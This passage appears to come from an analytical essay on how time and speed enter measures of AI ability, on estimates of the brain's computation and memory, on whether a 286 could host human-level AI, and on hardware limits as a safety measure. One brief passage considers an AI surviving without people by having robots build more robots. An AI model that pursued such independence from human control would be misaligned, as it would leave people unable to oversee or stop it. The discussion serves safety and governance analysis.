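METR's measure is the easiest to misread, because its unit is hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50 per cent of those that take an hour, and 20 per cent of those that take six hours. Its time horizon is one hour, whether it takes two minutes or a week to complete the one-hour tasks. Making it a hundred times as fast wouldn't change its time horizon unless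 it had been running out of time.

*AgentTime* points out that the time horizon uses human working time as a stand-in for difficulty. But harder tasks sometimes need less work, as in van der Linden's figures for human tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures tasks by how many hours they would take a human. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

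*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update to its measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Neither task has a quick way to check an answer, so fast guessing wouldn't help.

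In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo includes time in his definition of general intelligence. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A 1-second AGI, for example, would have to beat experts who have one second to answer a trivia question, recognise objects in a picture or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

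This definition fixes how long the experts have but leaves the system's time unspecified. Suppose *t* is one hour, and a machine needs a week to give better answers than any expert can give in an hour. The machine counts as a 1-hour AGI if its time is unlimited, but not if it also has only an hour. Limiting the machine to *t* gives a fixed-time score, which favours quick systems when *t* is small. Giving it unlimited time produces an untimed score, which brings back the problem of exhaustive search. Either reading is workable if the examiner states which one applies, and increasing *t* raises the standard in both cases, because people do better work with more time.

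Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the 4.5-hour time limit, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). The time limit would give very little advantage to a system that only guessed quickly, because olympiad problems require full proofs. But it restricts only clock time, so a company could fit more computation into the same 4.5 hours by using many more processors.

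*TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a model that makes predictions from a table of data. It uses different deadlines because, according to the paper, producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities. A fast, mediocre agent might win at 240 seconds, but it would have to keep improving its solution to win at 1,200.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions rather than time. It places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people on average, and beat the human standard on 96 per cent of levels.

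The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that OpenAI had adapted to it and 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software. Even if examiners leave time out of a comparison, they still have to decide how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system.

A system that tries actions at random gains nothing on ARC-AGI-3 by trying them faster, because every attempt counts against its score. However, like Legg and Hutter's formula, ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize thinking between actions. A system that tries a million sequences of moves on an accurate copy of the puzzle in its memory can score as well as one that saw the solution at once.

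## Whether a given computer could host human-level AI

With a modern engine, a home computer from the mid-1990s could have played chess at Garry Kasparov's level. Repeating that experiment for human thought in general would require a program that could match people at everything. Lacking such a program, researchers estimate how much computation the brain does, then ask whether a given computer can do as much.

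### Estimates based on the brain

Robot vision provided one early estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, compares vision programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match the retina.
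3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checks his figure for the brain against chess. He rates Deep Blue's chess hardware at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure, and finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Stockfish 8 later needed only 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's rating, about 44,000 times less than Deep Blue had. Deep Blue's program needed far more computing power than chess at that level requires, so the comparison gives Moravec's estimate little support.

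In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joe Carlsmith considers four methods and gives most weight to counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also scales up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did. Neural networks that predict how the retina's cells fire need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would mean 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina in the same way gives only 10¹² to 10¹⁵. The remaining methods use the brain's energy supply and the amount of communication inside it. Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and he puts the chance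 that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10 per cent.

An amount of computing power can be enough for human-level AI without being necessary. Carlsmith gives the analogy that counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows that this many can span the river, but somebody may be able to build a bridge with far fewer.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but argues for lower numbers, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals per second at 1 FLOP each. He would then divide the result by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood what the neurons compute wouldn't have to imitate the neurons themselves, though he doesn't justify the size of this reduction in detail. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

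In December 2025 Byrnes added a comparison with video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to run games in real time on a PC with a thousand times the clock rate. But in the 1990s, imperfect imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, usually with small corrections for particular games. Similarly, an estimate of the computation needed to copy the brain in detail could be higher than what human-level AI requires.

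Jacob Cannell, a commenter, objects that graphics cards reach their full rates only in dense multiplication. He estimates that human-level AI would require about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on such hardware, because most of the cards' operations would be on zeros.

Like Byrnes's figure, the other estimates depend on the brain's speed, so they describe a computer that is both human-level and human-speed. If people saw, thought and moved at half their present speed but made the same decisions, every estimate would fall by half.

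Byrnes thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He puts the chance at 85 per cent that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough to run it at 20 per cent of human speed or more.

### Calculating the slowdown

A computer with fewer FLOP/s than the brain-based figure would take longer than a person over the same thought:

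slowdown = FLOP/s needed for human speed ÷ FLOP/s the computer delivers

If running a human-level AI at human speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a computer that performs 10¹² FLOP/s would run it 1,000 times slower. It would need 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to do the thinking a person does in a day. The table shows how long one day's thinking would take under three estimates of the FLOP/s needed for human speed.

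| Computer | If human speed takes 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | 10 days | 2.7 years | 270 years |
| 10⁹ FLOP/s | 27 years | 2,700 years | 270,000 years |

If a human-level AI program fits in a computer's memory, the computer can run it without losing quality, but with too few FLOP/s it will be too slow to be useful. Nobody could use a computer that took 2,700 years to do a day's thinking.

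Moravec gives two examples of slow computers doing good work. Robot vision programs that find objects in a cluttered bin need about 10,000 MIPS to work at a practical speed, but researchers ran them at 10 MIPS and waited an hour or so. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The run took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. A computer running at 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain, could have found the same proof in about a second and a half.

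The slowdown also applies to learning. If a program learned as people do and needed 20 years of experience at human speed, a computer running it 1,000 times slower would take 20,000 years to train it. The computer's owner could avoid this by copying a program already trained on a faster computer. Moravec expected robot makers to work this way, with big computers at the factory and modest ones in the robots.

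### Why clock rates don't measure speed of thought

People sometimes estimate the speed of machine thought from clock rates instead of FLOP/s. Neurons fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while a graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times, so AI would seem to think at least ten million times as fast as people. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil shows why this is wrong by following one token through an A100, an older AI chip from Nvidia:

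1. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks.
2. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A large language model may have about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each has to wait for the one before. That makes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds per token.

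The chip can therefore produce about 50 tokens per second in sequence, which Erdil equates to roughly 20 words. A fast typist manages perhaps one word per second, so by this comparison the model is about 20 times as fast, not ten million times. He adds that a model with fewer layers would be faster still but would write worse.

Erdil's argument also implies that the slowdown formula gives only the smallest possible slowdown, and the real one may be much larger. A chip can process many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, and more chips can process more requests, but no single request necessarily finishes sooner. A thousand computers with 10¹² FLOP/s each have 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total, but they might be unable to run one mind at human speed, because each step of its thinking would have to wait for results from the other machines.

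### Memory

Waiting doesn't give a computer more memory. If a program needs to keep 10 GB of information and the computer can store only 1 GB, the program won't work however long it runs. Carlsmith's estimates leave memory aside, so a computer could meet his FLOP/s figure and still be unable to hold the program.

Moravec allows one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes. Byrnes arrives at a far smaller figure by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model from 2020:

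1. With compression, GPT-3 might take up 100 GB.
2. Byrnes guesses that it knows about 100 times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's share would then take up about 1 GB, or roughly 10¹⁰ bits.
3. That kind of knowledge occupies perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 GB.

As a check, Byrnes notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit to about 100 GB, after another forum member reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, for example, had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, which Byrnes thinks would take about 3 GB as compressed text and possibly much more.

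The Intel 286, a 1982 processor discussed in an argument about the smallest computer that could host human-level AI, can address at most 16 MB of memory.

| Estimate of what a person has stored | Size | Multiple of 16 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 12.5 GB | about 800 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | about 6,000 |
| Moravec | 100 TB | about 6 million |

One of the commenters who doubt the low figures points out that Byrnes assumes a 2022 language model already contains everything that human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes asks in reply what the extra hundreds of gigabytes would contain. He thinks people outperform such models because they are better at figuring out unfamiliar things, not because they have stored more. His reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much stored knowledge that skill depends on.

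Cannell accepts that the brain may hold much less information than its synapses could, but argues that compact storage is slow to use because a program has to do more computation each time it retrieves something. This is a good objection to the claim that a single graphics card could run human-level AI at human speed. It doesn't rule out human-level quality at a lower speed, since the extra computation only makes the program slower.

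Byrnes also came to accept that a mind needs more memory while learning than its finished knowledge takes up. It may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. A computer with just enough memory to hold an expert's knowledge might therefore have too little to learn it.

### Disks and recomputation

A computer with too little memory can use external storage. A 286 can't address 12.5 GB at once, but it can read a disk piece by piece. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI*, a proposal to ban powerful computers, treats any drive that the computer controls as additional, slower memory. A cassette recorder adds little, because a person has to press its buttons.

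A computer with too little memory can keep data on a disk, but reading it back takes longer. At one megabyte per second, reading all 12.5 GB would take about three and a half hours, so a program that searched everything it knew before each thought would have about seven thoughts a day. Byrnes doubts that people search their memories like this. If somebody shows you a painting that resembles a drawing from your schooldays, you may not notice the resemblance until they mention the drawing, so most of what you know must be dormant most of the time. A program that needed only 1 per cent of its memory for a thought could read it in about two minutes.

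Recomputing things instead of storing them also saves space but takes more time. A program doesn't need a table of square roots if it can calculate them, but it can't calculate the name of a town's mayor or a drug's side effects without the relevant facts. At Byrnes's rate of 3 GB for 9,000 books, 16 MB would hold about 50 books, with no room for the program. A mind with 50 books might reason very well about their contents, but it couldn't do the work of a doctor or a lawyer without a library as external storage.

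Memory is an absolute limit only for a computer cut off from the outside, and only to the extent that its work depends on facts it can't derive.

### Could a 286 think at human speed?

Yudkowsky has made the boldest claim about small computers. He says, in a conversation that Byrnes quotes, that a superintelligence could probably achieve "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with less fine motor control. He thinks human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

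One critic tested the claim about the 286 by calculating whether the chip could catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. The critic assumed that the computer must find the ball in three small black-and-white images to work out its path:

1. Each image has 320 × 240 pixels, or 76,800. At 12.5 megahertz, one clock cycle takes 80 nanoseconds.
2. The chip moves two pixels at a time, and each move takes four cycles. The critic gives this as 220 nanoseconds, but four cycles of 80 nanoseconds come to 320. Loading an image therefore takes about 12 milliseconds on these assumptions, not 8.5.
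3. A simple image filter needs nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. At 13 cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, that makes 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds.
4. Filtering a whole image takes 76,800 × 14.4 microseconds, or about 1.1 seconds.

Three images would take 3.3 seconds. A ball thrown from four metres away at five metres per second arrives in 0.8 seconds, so the computer would still be working on the first image. The error in the loading time makes no difference, because filtering takes about 90 times as long.

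An engineer who had written such programs replied that nobody would filter every pixel on a slow computer. Taking one pixel from each 4 × 4 square leaves 4,800, and filtering those takes about 0.07 seconds. With a camera that covers 60 degrees, a tennis ball four metres away would be about five pixels wide in the full image but only one or two in the reduced one. The program would therefore have to check the full image wherever it detected a possible ball. Once it found the ball, it could search only the nearby area in later images. The engineer had used this method to raise a program from 8 images per second at full processor load to 30 at 5 per cent load, which cut the work per image by a factor of 75.

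Moravec's survey of robot vision supports the engineer. A 1 MIPS computer can track a white spot on a mottled background in real time if the program is very carefully written. The critic's own cycle counts imply that the 286 performs about 1.25 million multiplications and additions per second, so it may be able to catch a ball against a plain background.

Yudkowsky claimed that a 286 could be human-level and run at human speed, so a test with a deadline, such as the ball test, is fair, although this one turned out to be too easy. The ball test would be irrelevant if he had claimed only that a 286 could be human-level.

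Comparing the chip with the brain makes the claim look much less likely. If one of the chip's operations does about as much work as one FLOP, a 286 running 1.25 million operations per second has an 80-millionth of the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes allows the brain. A program would have to get by with that fraction of the computation to run at human speed. One that needed the full amount would take two and a half years to do a second of human thought. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts personal computers in 1995 at about 30 MIPS, so the same second would take one of them about 39 days.

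This comparison doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because 10¹⁴ is an estimate of how much computing power is enough, and less might do. Stockfish managed with 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's computing power, which shows that a successful program can use far more than necessary. But 80 million is a much larger factor than 44,000, and chess requires very little knowledge of the world. Byrnes thinks 16 MB is too small to hold the knowledge a person uses, and that a 286 would be too slow to compensate by recomputing what it couldn't store. His memory argument is a stronger objection than the ball example, because a better vision program wouldn't solve the memory problem.

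### Language models on 1990s computers

Hobbyists have run small language models on computers from this period. Yeo (2025) ran one on MS-DOS, while EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a test on a Pentium II. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*, the Pentium II computer had a 350 MHz processor and 128 MB of memory. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second.

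| Computer | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 2.08 | – | – |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 15.32 | 0.43 | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 39.31 | 1.03 | 0.0093 |

For all three models on the Pentium II, the number of parameters multiplied by the speed is between 9 and 16 million, as expected if the computer must process every parameter for each token. A larger model is slower in proportion to its size, but an old processor can do the same arithmetic as a new one.

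At 0.0093 tokens per second, the largest model would need almost two minutes per token and about 12 hours for a page of 400 tokens. That is about 270 times slower than a person typing, by Erdil's conversion. TechSpot reports that the computer achieved this speed, but EXO Labs notes that the figure is based on benchmarks, so it may not have been measured over a complete answer. At four bytes per parameter, the model would take up 4 GB, over 30 times the computer's memory, so most of it would have to stay on the disk.

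None of these models shows that a Pentium II can host human-level AI. The smallest ones write simple stories. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* (2026) recommends trying a different model, with 1 billion parameters, on an ordinary PC, and says that local models usually come across as at least as smart as a fifth grader (a child of about ten). That is one person's impression, not a test result. If it is right, a computer from the 1990s could hold a conversation at that level by post.

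### Limits on hardware as a safety measure

Some people hope to prevent dangerous AI by limiting the computers people may own. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI* sorts five machines by how safe they would be. The last column of the table shows how long each machine would take to do one day of human thought, if thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory | The proposal's verdict | Time for a day's thought |
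|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25,000 | 64 KB | Almost certainly safe | 110 million years |
| Cray-1 | 160 million | 8 MB | Probably safe | 17,000 years |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 13.5 billion | 4 GB | Unknown | 200 years |
| IBM's Watson | 80 trillion | 16 TB | Probably dangerous | 12.5 days |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 60,000 trillion | 1,000 TB | Almost certainly dangerous | 24 minutes |

Under the proposal, a program would be about a million times smarter on Watson than on a Cray-1. Watson performs 500,000 times as many operations per second, so the program would run up to 500,000 times faster, but how much smarter it would be depends on its performance curve and on what it could do with more memory. A rule that makes a program slow therefore doesn't necessarily make its plans bad.

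A safe limit would also have to be below the minimum computing speed that human-level AI needs, but brain-based estimates such as Carlsmith's show only how much is enough. Suppose a regulator wants a year of human thought to take any legal computer at least a century. If matching human speed requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the limit should be 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it requires only 10¹³, the limit should be 10¹¹. If somebody finds a program a thousand times more efficient than the brain, even 10¹¹ is too high.

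The proposal's evidence that a Cray-1 is reasonably safe is that programmers have had computers this powerful on their desks since the late 1990s without creating human-level AI. This is weak evidence about what the hardware could do, because programmers in 1996 also had computers capable of playing chess at Kasparov's level, and none of their programs came close. It is better evidence against an accident, which is its purpose in the proposal.

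#### How slow is too slow to matter?

The answer depends on whether the task has a deadline. Byrnes considers whether an AI could survive without people by operating robots that build more robots. He says this scenario would be basically unworkable if each robot needed a data centre with 10,000 graphics cards to act in real time. Slowness protects people in this case, but it protects them much less against a plan or design that would be just as harmful a few years later.

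Electricity also makes very slow thinking expensive. Suppose a computer uses 100 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the computer thinks 1,000 times slower than a person, a day's worth of human thought costs about $240, which some people would pay for expert work. The same thought costs $240,000 if the computer is a million times slower, and nearly everyone would hire a person instead.

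#### Slow copies

A thousand copies of a mind that runs 1,000 times slower than a person do as much thinking in total as one person. After a year, each copy has had about nine hours of thought. If a job splits into a thousand independent pieces of nine hours, such as checking a thousand programs for errors, the copies finish it within the year. But a job that needs a month of continuous thought, with every step depending on the last, takes about 82 years, however many copies there are.

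A limit on each computer restricts long chains of reasoning more than total work. To allow for clusters, the proposal sets the limit at least a thousand times below its estimate of a safe level. That margin may be too small, because about 6,000 Raspberry Pis have as many FLOP/s as Watson, although they would lose much of that capacity waiting for one another. A limit on the size of data centres, by contrast, restricts how many copies of an AI can run but not the speed of each, which depends on how quickly a chip finishes one step and starts the next.

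#### Faster chips and better programs

A limit that relies on computers being slow won't last if new chips remain legal. If thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a computer with 10⁹ FLOP/s needs 2,700 years to do a day's thinking. But if chips double in speed every two years, a computer about a thousand times as fast will be available in 20 years and will do the same thinking in 2.7 years. The proposal would therefore stop the production of powerful chips and remove the existing ones.

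Even then, programs could improve. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo cited a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. At that pace, the same chip could do a thousand times as much in about 13 years. The pace was measured on existing programs and may not continue, but a ban on chips alone wouldn't stop programs from becoming more efficient.

#### Limits on memory

Waiting longer doesn't ease a limit on memory the way it eases a limit on speed. According to the proposal, a Commodore 64 can't speak fluently because an ordinary vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit in its 64 KB without compression. A plain list of 10,000 English words already takes up about 76 KB. SHRDLU, an early program that could converse about toy blocks, needed roughly 512 KB for fewer than 500 words.

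But a memory limit works only if it also covers disks and networks. About 190,000 Commodore 64s have 12.5 GB of memory between them, and a single one with a large enough disk could have as much storage. Either setup would be extraordinarily slow, so the protection would again depend on how long the computation takes.

The limits that might work are therefore very strict. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* suggests that hardware might have to go back to the level of home computers from about 1985 before anyone could be sure. Byrnes's estimate also suggests that strict limits would be needed. He writes that if one gaming PC is enough, the technology will be abundant and ungovernable without extraordinary measures. By early 2023, people had reportedly bought 130,000 of the graphics cards he has in mind, mostly for home use. Limiting only the computers that can train such a system would be less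 drastic, but he expects copies of trained systems to leak eventually, and running a copy takes far less computation than training the original.
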